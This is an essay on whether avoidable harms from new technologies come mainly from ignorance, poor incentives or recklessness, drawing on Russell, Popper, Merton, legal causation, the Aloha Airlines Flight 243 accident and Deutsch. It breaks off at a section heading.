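# Ignorance, poor incentives and recklessness as causes of avoidable harm from new technologies, and what each implies for precaution

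## The three explanations and what "main cause" means

People who look back on a harm from a new technology often conclude that somebody could have prevented it, but they disagree about what went wrong. Some say that people didn't know enough to act better. Others blame incentives, because the people who made the decision gained from it while other people bore the danger. Still others blame recklessness, saying that decision makers saw a grave danger and went ahead anyway. This disagreement matters because a society that mistakes one cause for another will fund the wrong remedy, such as research into a danger that everyone involved already understands.

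Partial driving automation shows how one set of facts can support all three accounts. The car steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver must keep watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes involving Ford cars with such systems. In one, in San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked away from the road and glanced back very little. Ford's monitoring system did not stop this, because a brief glance forward reset the timer for the distraction alert.

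According to the ignorance explanation, the problem is missing data, and nobody knew well enough how people behave when the car does most of the driving. No federal rule requires carmakers to record what a partial automation system was doing before a crash, so police, investigators, regulators and the carmakers themselves work from patchy information. The federal crash figures are probably incomplete as a result.

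An economist would explain the same missing rule by poor incentives. Recording costs money and may produce evidence for a lawsuit, and an alert that sounds every time the driver glances away annoys the buyer. People in other cars bear part of the risk but have no say in the design. So the people who could have changed things may have had little reason to, whatever they knew. This is a conjecture about motives that the crash findings do not prove.

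The third explanation, recklessness, starts with the driver. Most adults know that looking away from a fast road is dangerous, and if this driver knew it and kept doing it, missing data explains little of the crash. The same may be true of the designers if they understood how drivers would use the glance that reset the timer, but we can't tell from the crash what they believed at the time.

*Avoidable harm* means harm that some feasible change in people's knowledge, rewards or choices would have prevented. Without the word "feasible", every car crash would count as avoidable, since nobody had to build cars. An avoidable harm is not always one that someone should have prevented, because the drawbacks of prevention can outweigh its benefits. An *emerging technology* is one so new that experience has not yet shown what it does in wide use, and whose design, uses and rules are still changing.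 Partial driving automation, unlike the ordinary car, fits this definition.

A rough way to tell the three explanations apart is to change one thing about a decision and hold the rest fixed. Ignorance explains the harm if the same people, with the same rewards, would have acted differently had they known the fact they lacked. Incentives explain it if, with the same knowledge, they would have acted differently had they been made to pay for the damage they did to others. Economists call the cost of such damage an externality when it falls on outsiders. Recklessness, which lawyers define as conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, explains the harm if a person of ordinary caution, with the same knowledge and rewards, would have refused. The same harm often meets more than one of these tests, which causes much of the confusion over "main causes".

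### Russell, Popper and the origin of the dispute

This disagreement is older than most of the technologies it now concerns. In the early 1920s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, an essay on what science might do for human happiness, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a reply. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) argued that science gives the holders of power more of whatever they want. This benefits the world if they want good things, but Russell thought that in his own day they mostly wanted bad ones, above all victory over rival groups. "Science is no substitute for virtue," he wrote. *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* (Rubin, 2005) points out that Haldane described horrors too, and that the two men's real disagreement was about moral progress. Haldane expected morality to adapt to new material conditions, while Russell doubted that people could produce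 enough kindliness.

Greed plays a small part in Russell's account. He observed that two rival oil businesses could combine and both grow richer, but that combining would take the zest out of life. He compared them to football teams, which could score far more goals by taking turns to kick the ball over each line but don't, because the point is to win. If he was right, changing the financial incentives would have done little to prevent the harms he feared. That puts him closer to the recklessness explanation than to the poor incentives one, although the wish to beat a rival is also a kind of incentive, which institutions can strengthen or weaken.

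Russell also conceded a point that weakens his own side. He wrote that if people acted in the way most likely to bring about the ends they deliberately desire, intelligence would be enough to make the world almost a paradise, because what benefits one person in the long run mostly benefits others too. But their passions keep them from seeing this. His example, whose source he admitted he had forgotten, was the early Quaker shopkeepers. They refused to haggle because they thought asking more than they would accept was a lie, and customers liked the fixed prices so much that the shopkeepers grew rich. Other shopkeepers could have done the same out of self-interest, but none saw that it would pay. So part of what Russell called a failing of the heart is a mistake about what is in people's own interest.

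After the atomic bomb, Russell put the case more sharply. *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952) described a race between "human skill as to means and human folly as to ends", and Russell thought that the species had survived so far through ignorance and incompetence. *Knowledge and Wisdom* (1952) gives the example of a physicist who studies the atom out of disinterested curiosity and so hands "powerful lunatics" the means of destroying the human race. Anyone who blames harm on ignorance has to explain why ignorance was protective here. The usual answer distinguishes knowing how to do something, which physicists did, from knowing what will follow and how to guard against it. "Lack of knowledge" can therefore only mean lack of the particular knowledge that would have prevented the harm, which a general increase in learning may or may not include.

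Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, disagreed with Russell in a 1956 lecture, "The History of Our Time: An Optimist's View". He summarized Russell's view as that we are clever, perhaps too clever, and also wicked. Popper argued instead that we are good, "perhaps a little too good, but we are also a little stupid". He called this view hopeful because he thought limited stupidity was easier to combat than wickedness, since good people who are not very clever are usually eager to learn.

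Popper drew his evidence from politics. He said that modern wars are fundamentally religious wars, fought over competing theories of how to make a better world. He thought Hitler and Stalin won most of their followers by appealing to a kind of morality and asking for sacrifices. One of his examples was a 1942 pamphlet in which the then Bishop of Bradford supported Stalin's system and condemned Western society as the work of the devil. Popper had no doubt that the bishop was sincere, but said moral fervour had blinded him to the torture in Stalin's prisons, which others could easily see.

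Popper said he was certain that righteous stupidity kills more people than wickedness does, but he offered no count to support this. He also set aside the dictators and their immediate helpers to look at their followers, which may be the right focus for a mass movement. With a technology, however, a handful of people sometimes decide the design and release date, and then their character matters a good deal. The bishop's stupidity, in Popper's sense, was a failure to take in existing facts about the prisons rather than a gap in the world's knowledge, so more research would not have cured it. Popper's remedy was criticism, because people who listen to one another and argue may get nearer to the truth.

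Nuclear weapons are the best case for comparing Popper and Russell. Popper recalled that around 1950 Russell had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union, before it had an atomic arsenal. Popper granted that, on purely rational grounds, letting Stalin acquire the power to destroy the world was the worse of two terrible alternatives. The United States still held back because, in Popper's account, aggressive war had become morally impossible for a free country. He told the story to show how good people had become. But if moral restraint prevented a war that calculation favoured, then the absence of such restraint could cause one, however well informed everybody was. In Popper's own example, morality has a causal role that is missing from his slogan. The physicist David Deutsch has since taken Popper's side of the quarrel much further, claiming that all evils are due to insufficient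 knowledge.

Neither Russell nor Popper paid much attention to decent, well-informed people who do damage because their position rewards it. Somewhat earlier work in the social sciences discusses such people.

### Merton's five sources of unanticipated consequences

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain systematically why deliberate acts produce results nobody intended or foresaw. He listed five sources of such results, and only the first is outright ignorance, where people's analysis is incomplete because they cannot anticipate everything.

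An error occurs when a person misjudges a situation or keeps to a habit that no longer fits it. For example, a driver who has looked away a hundred times without an accident may conclude that looking away is safe. Better knowledge might prevent this error, but the driver may already have known enough to judge the risk correctly, so error is a borderline case of ignorance.

The remaining sources are harder to describe as ignorance. Under "immediate interest", a person wants the near result so much that they do not consider the long-term one. Giving such a person the missing facts will help only a little, because the decision did not depend on them. Basic values can have the same effect, because they require or forbid an act whatever its results, so the person does not weigh the results. Popper's bishop fits here at least as well as under stupidity, which shows how easily two careful writers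 can assign the same case to different causes.

Merton's last source is the self-defeating prophecy, in which people believe a forecast of something they fear and act to prevent it, so it never happens. Nobody was ignorant in any useful sense, because the forecast fairly described what would have happened if people had done nothing. A successful warning about a new technology can therefore look just like a false alarm afterwards.

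So even in Merton's list, which covers only consequences that nobody anticipated, interest, values and the self-defeating prophecy are separate from plain ignorance. The list leaves out harm that a decision maker foresaw and accepted, because Merton was explaining something else. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that a person whose interests kept him from looking ahead still did not know what would happen. That is true, but he also had no reason to find out. Since both are true of the same person, we can't say which was "mainly" responsible until we define "mainly".

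### The but-for test and a hundred harms

Lawyers have the most practice with this sort of problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the *but-for test*, which dominates in English-speaking courts. Under this test, a defendant's act is a cause in fact if the victim would not have suffered the harm but for that act.

In a crash like the one in San Antonio, we can assume for illustration that an attentive driver would have braked in time, that a stricter monitor would have brought the driver's eyes back to the road, and that a recording rule would have exposed the weak monitor early enough for the maker to fix it. The inattention, the lax design and the missing data then each pass the but-for test, because each was necessary, though none was sufficient alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts in ordinary cases of this type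 commonly hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm. The but-for test can't identify the main cause, because it only establishes whether each factor was necessary.

The but-for test also fails when two factors are each enough to produce the harm without the other, which lawyers call overdetermination. For example, a maker may be unaware of a defect that he would have ignored anyway, because a recall costs more than the lawsuits. Telling him about the defect would not prevent the harm, and neither would making him pay for the injuries while he remains unaware of their cause. Neither ignorance nor poor incentives therefore passes the test alone, although together they account for the harm. Courts generally still impose liability when two culpable acts overlap in this way. Preventing the harm requires addressing both causes.

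A worked example makes the ambiguity exact. Suppose that a technology does 100 harms. Better knowledge is the only thing that would prevent 20 of them, and better incentives are the only thing that would prevent another 30. Either change would prevent the remaining 50. Knowledge can then claim 20 + 50 = 70 harms, and incentives can claim 30 + 50 = 80. The two claims add up to 150, although there were only 100 harms, because each side counts the shared 50 as its own. Both claims are correct. What a second reform achieves depends on what the first has already done:

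| Change that comes first | Harms it prevents | Further harms the other change then prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | 70 | 30 (from incentives) |
| Better incentives | 80 | 20 (from knowledge) |

So once incentives are fixed, better knowledge prevents only 20 more harms. A researcher who says "ignorance causes 70 per cent of the damage" and an official who says "research would now prevent 20 per cent of the damage" can both be right about the same set of harms.

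The conclusion reverses if the shared 50 are overdetermined harms, which stop only when knowledge and incentives both improve. Better knowledge alone then prevents 20 and better incentives alone prevent 30, so their separate totals add up to 50. But once incentives are fixed, better knowledge prevents 70 more. In this example, whether research is worth funding after incentives are reformed depends entirely on how the two causes combine, which can't be worked out from either cause's own total.

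The same arithmetic appears in epidemiological data. Epidemiologists usually measure a cause by its population attributable fraction, roughly the share of cases that would disappear if nobody had the exposure. These fractions can add up to more than 100 per cent. The Canadian study *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains why, using heart disease as an example. Some cases arise from smoking, inactivity and too little fruit and vegetables acting together, so they are counted under each cause. This overlap helps a health service because it can choose which of the causes to tackle.

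Statisticians can make the shares add up to the total, but only by adopting a convention. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, split the total according to a chosen order of causes, as each row of the table above does. Another method averages over the possible orders. In the first version of the example, that gives knowledge (70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 45 harms and incentives (80 + 30) ÷ 2 = 55. These figures add up to 100 and are meant to divide the harms fairly between the two causes, but no actual policy would prevent 45 harms.

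Percentages can mislead in two other ways. The first is when people subtract one cause's share from the total and attribute the remainder to something else. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that people have taken a figure of about 25 per cent for the major risk factors of breast cancer to imply that the other 75 per cent is not understood. The same subtraction applied to the 100 harms would attribute only the 20 not assigned to incentives to ignorance, although better knowledge would prevent 70. The second is when people add separate shares together. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an invented example of two exposures that no worker has at the same time. Calculated separately, their shares of cancers are 16.7 and 37.5 per cent, which add up to 54.2, but their joint share is only about 44 per cent. The formula for each separate figure leaves the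 other exposure's cancers out of the total, so the percentages are shares of different totals.

### Three readings of "main cause"

When an event has several necessary factors, people usually call one of them the cause and treat the rest as background. Lipton describes this as the everyday distinction between causes and "mere conditions". People pick the cause for different reasons, however, and they use "main cause" to make at least three different claims.

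"Main cause" can mean the factor whose removal would prevent the most harm. In the first version of the example, that factor is poor incentives, by 80 to 70, as long as nothing has been fixed yet.

"Main cause" can also mean the factor that is cheapest to change or, more usefully, the one where changing it prevents the most harm for the money. Suppose that better knowledge costs £7 million and better incentives cost £40 million. Knowledge then costs £100,000 per harm prevented and incentives £500,000, so knowledge comes first although it prevents less in total. After that, the incentive reform still costs £40 million but has only 30 harms left to prevent, at about £1.3 million each, and may or may not still be worth doing. None of this can be worked out from a cause's share of the harm. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* argues that public health officials cannot judge from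 an attributable share how preventable a cause is, technically, socially, economically or ethically, and that they can easily misuse such shares to rank preventable causes.

The last claim is that this factor deserves the blame. Besides the but-for test, the law requires proximate cause, and some of the rules for proximate cause closely follow culpability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an earlier wrongdoer can escape liability when a later person voluntarily does something highly culpable that brings about the harm. An intentional act by the later person usually has this effect, a reckless one sometimes does, and a merely careless one does not. Such a rule may assign responsibility fairly, but it can be a poor guide to prevention because it draws attention to the last and worst-behaved person in the chain, when an earlier change might have been easier and might have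 saved more people.

The psychologist Mark Alicke reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar division between "lantern", "handle" and "stain" criteria for singling out a cause. Under the lantern criterion, the cause is the abnormal factor that made the difference. Under the handle criterion, it is the factor people can change, and under the stain criterion, it is the one at fault. The handle and stain criteria closely match the readings above, but the lantern criterion matches only loosely, because an abnormal factor need not be the one whose removal prevents the most harm.

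American road safety statistics show how different meanings of "main cause" can be confused. *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used a survey of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. Investigators looked for the "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the last event in the causal chain. NHTSA attributed this reason to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes and to a failed or worn part of the vehicle in about 2 per cent. The agency warned that the critical reason was neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) complained that organisations went on citing the figure as proof that human error causes crashes, and that the Transportation Secretary, Elaine Chao, did the same on television in January 2018.

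Because the method identifies only the last link, it doesn't show overlap like that which made the earlier example add up to 150. A driver's mistake may come last in a crash that a barrier, a lower speed limit or a better alert would also have prevented. The 94 per cent figure therefore doesn't tell us whether road design could prevent most of the same crashes or hardly any.

Decisions about technology need the first two readings. People choosing between funding research, changing liability rules and delaying a release need to know how much harm each would prevent, given what is already in place, and what each would require giving up. Blame matters indirectly, because rules about who pays for injuries can change conduct. A company that expects to pay for the injuries its product causes has a reason to look for defects before selling it. Decision-makers should count that effect along with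 the effects of the other measures.

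## Kinds of ignorance, and accidents that nobody could have foreseen

People who blame a harm on ignorance often don't say whose ignorance. In *collective ignorance*, nobody had the knowledge that would have prevented the harm. In *local ignorance*, somebody had it, but the people who made the decision did not. Suppose a chemical factory is about to combine two substances that explode when mixed. If no chemist has studied the pair, the factory needs an experiment. If the reaction is in a standard handbook, the factory needs somebody who has read the handbook, and an experiment would waste money.

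The Japan Science and Technology Agency's Failure Knowledge Database, a collection of engineering failures, distinguishes ignorance from causes that nobody could have foreseen. In *About Failure Mandalas*, the project's supervisor, Yotarou Hatamura (2005), sorted the causes of failure into ten kinds and grouped them by who was responsible. He held nobody responsible for an "Unknown Cause", such as a phenomenon that people could not foresee with the knowledge of the time, but he held the individual responsible for "Ignorance", by which he meant not knowing a well-known, standard way to prevent a failure.

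The two need different remedies. Hatamura thought that failures from unknown phenomena could ultimately be beneficial, because much scientific and technological progress began as a response to them. He was gloomier about well-known dangers. He wrote that businesses work hard to compile case studies of their failures, but hardly anyone uses them, and the same failures happen again. One purpose of the database was to put old knowledge into a form that people could find and apply.

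Some of Hatamura's smaller categories are hard to tell apart. If existing theory could explain a phenomenon but nobody had met it in that setting before, he counted the cause as unknown and blamed nobody. If a chemical reacted badly because nobody had researched it properly, he blamed the individual for "Insufficient Analysis or Research". In both cases nobody had the answer, though the science of the day could have supplied it. The only difference is whether somebody ought to have looked, which depends on people's duties and can't be settled by listing what was known.

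People also differ in whether they notice that they lack an answer. Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, a review of safety in the chemical industry, separate risks that a company knows it doesn't understand from risks that it hasn't noticed at all. They reproduce a grid from the European Process Safety Centre in which missing knowledge calls for research, and missing awareness calls for constant attention and safety studies. Where both are missing, the company needs all of these and must keep asking "what else?" Combining this with the difference between collective and local ignorance gives the factory four possible situations:

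| | The factory knows that it lacks an answer | The factory hasn't noticed a gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody else has the answer** | Look it up or ask an expert | Training, warnings and inspections from people who know |
| **Nobody has the answer** | Research and tests aimed at the question | Varied tests, small trials and close study of anything surprising |

A manager who suspects the answer and avoids finding out is a different case, wilful ignorance, which has more in common with recklessness.

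Lindhout and colleagues complain that companies often treat an unknown risk as one they can do nothing about. Nearly all unknown risks in chemical companies seem to be only partly unknown, and the companies then neglect the part they do know.

### How a design can pass its tests and still be wrong

In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that warnings had gone unheeded before each one. He called such disasters failures of foresight, and most later researchers have studied why people miss the warnings. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents have no warnings that anyone could have recognised beforehand.

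Downer illustrates his argument about tests in a later essay, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), with a soil bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn crop waste into alcohol. Researchers in Oregon added the leftover sludge, containing the live bacterium, to soil where wheat was growing, and the wheat died within two weeks. The bacterium had done its damage by interacting with other organisms in the soil. According to Downer, the US Environmental Protection Agency first tested it in sterile soil, which contains no such organisms, so those tests could not have revealed the danger.

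People disagree about how close this came to disaster. The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials, and her critics said her fears went beyond the published evidence. The example still shows how a test can miss a danger.

1. A test is useful because it differs from the real world. It is safer, cheaper or easier to control, so the testers have to leave things out.
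2. The testers include what they think matters. But the things that might matter are potentially infinite, and the testers can control only a few. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance.
3. To decide what matters, the testers rely on a theory of how the technology works, and this is often the theory that the designers used.
4. If that theory is wrong, the design may be dangerous, and the test may leave out the very conditions that would reveal the danger.

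Downer defines an *epistemic accident* as one that occurs because a technological assumption proves false, although people had good reason to hold it beforehand. He argues that such accidents must exist, because some accidents come from mistaken beliefs and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain. Strictly, this doesn't follow, since all the accidents might come from badly founded beliefs. But engineers rely on so many well-founded beliefs that some very likely have been false and caused accidents. The argument doesn't show how often this happens, though Downer himself thinks epistemic accidents are far outnumbered by failures that people could have avoided.

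He also calls epistemic accidents unavoidable, which is true of them as a group but not necessarily of each one. The researchers in Oregon caught the mistake about sterile soil by using different soil, and any single false assumption might be caught if somebody happens to try the right variation. But nobody can try every variation, so some false assumptions will go undetected.

### Why some accidents teach more than others

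Downer compares epistemic accidents with what the American sociologist Charles Perrow called *normal accidents*, which come from chance combinations of small, ordinary faults. Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Downer's summary, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves in the cooling system, and the backup valves happened to be closed. A hanging tag covered the indicator light that would have shown the operators this. A relief valve then failed, and a faulty light misled the operators about its position.

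Perrow thought such accidents were most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A complex system has many parts that affect one another in ways people don't expect. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so quickly and automatically that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the failure of one department won't immediately bring down another. An assembly line is simple but tightly coupled, because a single breakdown stops every step.

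A calculation with invented numbers shows why a normal accident is hard to learn from. Suppose a system has a billion possible sequences of small faults that end in disaster, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is then 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000, or about 63 per cent. After a disaster, the owners can make that exact sequence impossible, but 999,999,999 others remain, so the next year's risk is practically unchanged. The investigators also learn little about the parts, because they already knew that valves stick and lights fail.

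This is a little too gloomy. The owners of a plant can move an indicator light where no tag will cover it, which may interrupt many sequences of failures besides the one that happened. They can also make the system simpler or slower. But these are general precautions that they could have taken before the accident.

An epistemic accident has one specific cause, and every copy of the design shares it. If one of a hundred identical aircraft fails because of a hidden design flaw, the others will probably fail too as they reach the same condition, unless investigators find the flaw and engineers correct it. Two de Havilland Comets, early British jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. According to Downer, investigators could work out only after the second crash that the square windows were concentrating stress at their corners, and aircraft have had oval windows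 ever since.

So a society can prevent an epistemic accident from happening again if somebody finds out why it happened. If regulators kept testing altered bacteria in sterile soil and one strain ruined the world's farmland, Downer would not call that an epistemic accident, because the danger is now known. In the terms used above, the ignorance would now be local rather than collective.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

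Downer's main example is an accident over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. An Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had just reached 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight other people were seriously hurt, but the pilots landed the plane on Maui.

Engineers had two reasons to think this could not happen. They believed that fatigue cracks, which form as metal is repeatedly stretched, grow slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. They also believed that if the skin did tear, metal strips called tear straps would confine the damage. They expected the skin to flap open around one 10-inch panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches.

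Boeing had tested both beliefs. Its engineers thought the worst tear would come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights the aircraft was designed for, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 60 per cent of the number of cycles in the test.

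The difference was the glue that Boeing used, along with rivets, to join the fuselage panels on early 737s. The glue was meant to carry the load, but it was difficult to apply, and in places it didn't stick. In the Hawaiian air, salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, and the load shifted to the rivets. Tiny cracks then formed at many neighbouring rivet holes, a condition engineers call multiple site damage. Because the cracks lay in a row, they could suddenly join into one longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps could not contain.

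The test fuselage was new, dry and probably well glued, so it didn't crack in this way. Boeing's engineers had assumed that the number of flights was what mattered, and they built the test on the same assumption. Downer describes this pattern, and his account of why the tests missed the danger is convincing. But he also claims that the accident was neither foreseeable nor preventable, which is much harder to accept given the history of the joints.

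FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter that the accident investigators sent to the regulator, between them give this sequence:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Operators first report corrosion in the joints, and Boeing recommends sealing them |
| 1972 | Boeing drops the glued design from new aircraft and asks airlines to inspect older ones for corrosion |
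| 1974 | Boeing warns that long use with failed glue will cause fatigue cracks, and asks airlines to look for them |
| 1984 | Aloha reports the first such cracking in service |
| 1987 | A foreign airline reports more cases, Boeing recommends inspecting all the joints, and the regulator makes inspection of one pair compulsory |

The joint that failed in 1988 was not one of the two whose inspection was compulsory, although inspectors had already found cracks in joints other than those two. An employee of the regulator testified that those two were statistically more likely to crack, and that the agency had considered how much work a wider order would involve. Aloha had found a 7.5-inch crack in the joint that later failed, on another of its aircraft. In October 1987, Boeing found cracking at multiple sites while testing the rear section of a 737. This finding appears to conflict with Downer's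 statement that the aircraft performed in every test as the calculations predicted.

The airline's maintenance was also poor. Metal fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, but Aloha scheduled major checks by flight hours. It did one every 15,000 hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended. Because its flights averaged only about 24 minutes, an aircraft could make nearly 38,000 of them between checks. The airline also split each major check into 52 pieces, so nobody examined a whole aircraft at once. According to the NTSB, the inspector who first carried out the compulsory checks on the accident aircraft could not explain what signs of corrosion he should look for.

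The investigators blamed the maintenance programme by four votes to one. Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989) reports that the dissenter, Joseph Nall, wanted to spread responsibility across an airline system that had dealt too late with ageing aircraft. Aloha's president, Maurice Myers, said that the airline had complied with every requirement and that there was substantial evidence the cracks were undetectable. The FAA review contradicts his claim about the cracks, at least for the joint that Aloha had inspected and repaired. The electrical test that the regulator required would have revealed the cracks there if done properly.

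Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that maintenance anywhere looks messier up close than on paper. Some evidence supports him. In the days after the accident, Myers said that the regulator's inspectors had called their findings typical of airlines across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aloha Maintenance Checks Inadequate, FAA Found*. But poor maintenance is still a failing when it is common, and Aloha had more reason than most airlines to be careful, because its 737s built up flights faster than any other operator's and flew in salty air.

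Hardly anyone appreciated that small cracks could suddenly join up and defeat the tear straps, but it was widely known that these joints came unglued, corroded and cracked. The airline could have looked for cracks in every joint and repaired them without knowing that they could suddenly join up. So the knowledge that would probably have prevented the accident existed, and by the definition above the ignorance was mostly local.

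Yet the collective mistake helps explain why the known problem seemed less urgent than it was. When Boeing drew up extra inspections for older aircraft, it left out the fuselage skin because it believed that a torn skin would flap open and be obvious. Either better theory or better maintenance might have saved the aircraft. It is less clear how much an order to inspect every joint would have helped on its own. The NTSB said only that it may have made the accident less likely, and an airline that missed cracks in one joint could have missed them in others.

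The regulator, too, lacked information that others already had, a problem laboratory research could not have fixed. Boeing had examined Aloha's fleet in November 1987 and warned the airline that its aircraft had deteriorated, but it kept the findings between the two companies and denied the regulator's inspector access to them.

The entry on the Aloha flight in Japan's Failure Knowledge Database includes the phrases "Negligence of Inspection" and "Profit Oriented Policy", which suggest that someone was responsible for the failure. Downer accepts that readers may interpret the accident differently and says that his thesis should stand without it. His logic does hold without Aloha, but there is then less evidence that accidents of this kind are common enough to matter.

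Engineers learned from the accident. The regulator ordered $142 million of modifications to older Boeings, to be made at a set age or number of flights. The earlier policy had required modifications only after an inspection found a problem. Later rules required manufacturers to show through full-scale tests that widespread fatigue would not occur within an aircraft's intended life.

### Fukushima and the age of an assumption

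Downer suggests that the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 was also, at least in part, an epistemic accident. The plant's flood defences performed as intended, but the tsunami overwhelmed them. The designers had expected a smaller wave because they underestimated how large an earthquake could occur off the coast. Their estimate reflected the best seismology available when they designed the plant. Regulators used the same estimate when they modelled the defences, so their assessment could not reveal the error.

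In a footnote, Downer concedes that the Fukushima plant arguably did not reflect the best seismology available by the time of the accident. If we expect operators to reassess and rebuild their plants as the science changes, he says, Fukushima is less clearly an epistemic accident. This point deserves more than a footnote, because an assumption that was reasonable when engineers made it can become unreasonable decades later, even if the plant has not changed. Boeing's trust in the glued joints became unreasonable in the same way between the first tests and 1987.

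Whether an accident counts as epistemic therefore depends on which decision we are judging and when people made it. At Fukushima, the original design may have been blameless, but the later decision to leave the defences unchanged may not have been. That later decision is hard to judge, because the new seismology was contested and rebuilding a nuclear plant is expensive. A safety rule that covers only the original design would not apply to later decisions like this one.

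### Hindsight and excuses

*Hindsight bias* is people's tendency, once they know how something turned out, to think it was more predictable than it was. Downer believes it distorts most accounts of accidents. He argues that engineers who didn't know what the cracks in the Aloha plane meant could look at them and see nothing alarming, even though the cracks looked like obvious warnings after the flight.

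One way to guard against this bias is to rely on what people wrote before the accident. In 1974, Boeing warned that fatigue cracks would occur, ten years before anyone reported one in service. It also criticized Aloha's fleet in 1987, before the accident.

But even a written warning can seem more convincing after an accident than it should have seemed before. Suppose airlines receive 500 similarly serious warnings, and one concerns the part that later fails. That warning will seem decisive after the accident, even though it didn't stand out beforehand. To judge how much blame the airline and the regulator deserve, we would need to know how many equally serious warnings came to nothing, and accident reports rarely include this. That number would matter less in deciding whether they should have inspected the joints, because even a small chance of losing an aircraft full of people can justify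 a good deal of work.

The opposite worry is that Downer's idea gives careless operators an excuse. He expects some of them to use it that way. Myers had defended Aloha on similar grounds two decades before Downer's paper, arguing that the airline had followed the rules, nobody could have detected the cracks, and the whole industry had the same problem. Downer answers that blameless accidents can exist alongside culpable ones, and that we don't punish scientists when later work overturns their ideas about cancer. The comparison with scientists is weak, because an airline sells people seats on aircraft whose safety depends on its beliefs being right.

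More seriously, Downer offers no straightforward way to tell a blameless accident from one that only looks blameless. He admits that every epistemic accident will look foreseeable afterwards. Without such a test, operators and critics can always dispute whether an accident was blameless. Probably the best check is to ask what the people involved had in writing, how hard it would have been for them to look further, and whether they did the things they already knew they should do. Aloha does badly on the last question.

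### Why new technologies are different

Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more likely in innovative technologies. Engineers who build an aircraft from aluminium can draw on decades of research and experience, including many fatal crashes, while those who use a new composite have much less to draw on, even if the material is better. He thinks this is why manufacturers were so slow to give up aluminium. Perrow, by contrast, listed exotic new materials among the reasons aircraft are safe. Both could be right, since a new material may be stronger on average and still fail in ways nobody has seen.

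Collective ignorance should also make up a larger share of all ignorance when a technology is new. Local ignorance requires that somebody already has the answer, and less is known about a new technology. Suppose that in a technology's first decade, ten accidents result from false assumptions that nobody had reason to doubt, and ten from known dangers that somebody overlooked. If investigators then correct eight of the ten assumptions and nothing else changes, the next decade will have two accidents of the first kind and ten of the second, so the share caused by collective ignorance will fall from a half to a sixth. It may fall further, because the eight corrected assumptions are now known dangers that people can overlook.

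The numbers are invented, and only records of actual failures can show the real shares. They also apply only if the design stays much the same. Downer argues that aviation became so safe partly because its engineers kept to one basic jetliner design, so lessons from old crashes still applied to new aircraft. He concludes that no amount of testing can make a new and dangerous technology as safe without a similar history.

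People can also use an old technology in conditions that nobody has experience with. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and made of a familiar metal, but few if any aircraft had made so many flights in such salty air with such poor glue. The operator that uses a machine hardest is likely to encounter its hidden faults first, and Aloha was flying passengers under conditions that Boeing had never tested.

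## The argument that all avoidable harm comes from lack of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch writes that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge" in "Optimism", a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). If Deutsch is right, ignorance ultimately caused all of the Aloha accident, even the part that most people would blame on the airline's poor maintenance.

Deutsch calls this claim optimism, but he uses it mainly to explain failure. He thinks that whenever people try to improve something and fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time", and never because they have reached a limit on what reason can do. He doesn't promise success, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that nothing guarantees humanity won't start declining tomorrow.

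The argument begins with a premise about physics, which appears in Eliason's extracts from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Applied to avoidable harm, it runs like this:

1. Any change to the physical world, in a given time and with given resources, is either against the laws of nature or something people can achieve with the right knowledge.
2. Preventing a harm is such a change. If the harm was avoidable, the laws of nature allowed people to prevent it.
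3. So people with the right knowledge could have prevented it.
4. Nobody did prevent it, so the right knowledge was missing.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises without an extra assumption. Suppose a factory owner poisons a river because he doesn't want to pay for a filter, even though he knows that one would stop the poison and where to buy it. He already knows how to prevent the harm, so to keep the conclusion, Deutsch has to treat the owner's choice as a product of ignorance too.

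Deutsch also counts more things as evils than this report counts as avoidable harms. He regards death from old age as a problem of missing knowledge, because a body is a physical object and no law of physics forbids repairing it. But no feasible change today would prevent such deaths, so this report doesn't count them as avoidable.

### What Deutsch counts as knowledge

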